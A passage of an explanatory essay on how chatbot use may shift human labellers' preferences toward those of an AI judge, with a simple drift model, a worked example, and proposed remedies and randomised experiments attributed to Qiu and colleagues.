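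Qiu and colleagues call these results early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A narrower range of topics is also a weak sign of narrower beliefs, since people may have learned what a chatbot is good for.

Even a modest influence on people's views would make value priorities harder to check. Let j be the weight a judge puts on caution relative to frankness, and hₜ the weight that human labellers prefer in year t. If their preference moves a fraction α of the way towards the judge's each year, then

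$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \alpha\,(j - h_t)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the judge's weight is 1.5, the labellers start at 1.0 and α is 0.2. The gap between them shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.16 after five years. A developer who compared the judge with fresh labels each year would conclude that about two thirds of the error had gone, although nobody had changed the judge.

The swap test doesn't have this weakness, because the order of two answers shouldn't matter whatever people have become used to. Checks for length bias are less secure, because annotators who read long answers all day may come to expect them.

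A developer could keep the original labels as a fixed standard, or recruit labellers who rarely use chatbots. Both remedies have drawbacks. People sometimes change their minds for good reasons. A patient who has read many careful answers may have learned something about how unreliable averages are, and a developer using fixed labels would treat the patient's new view as an error. People who rarely use chatbots may also differ from other patients in ways that affect what they want to hear.

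Qiu and colleagues suggest that companies with their own chatbots could run randomised experiments to measure such effects. A company could give some users a franker version and others a more cautious one, then ask both groups a year later how they want to hear bad news. If the second group preferred more caution than the first, the company would know that it had partly caused its labellers' agreement with the judge.
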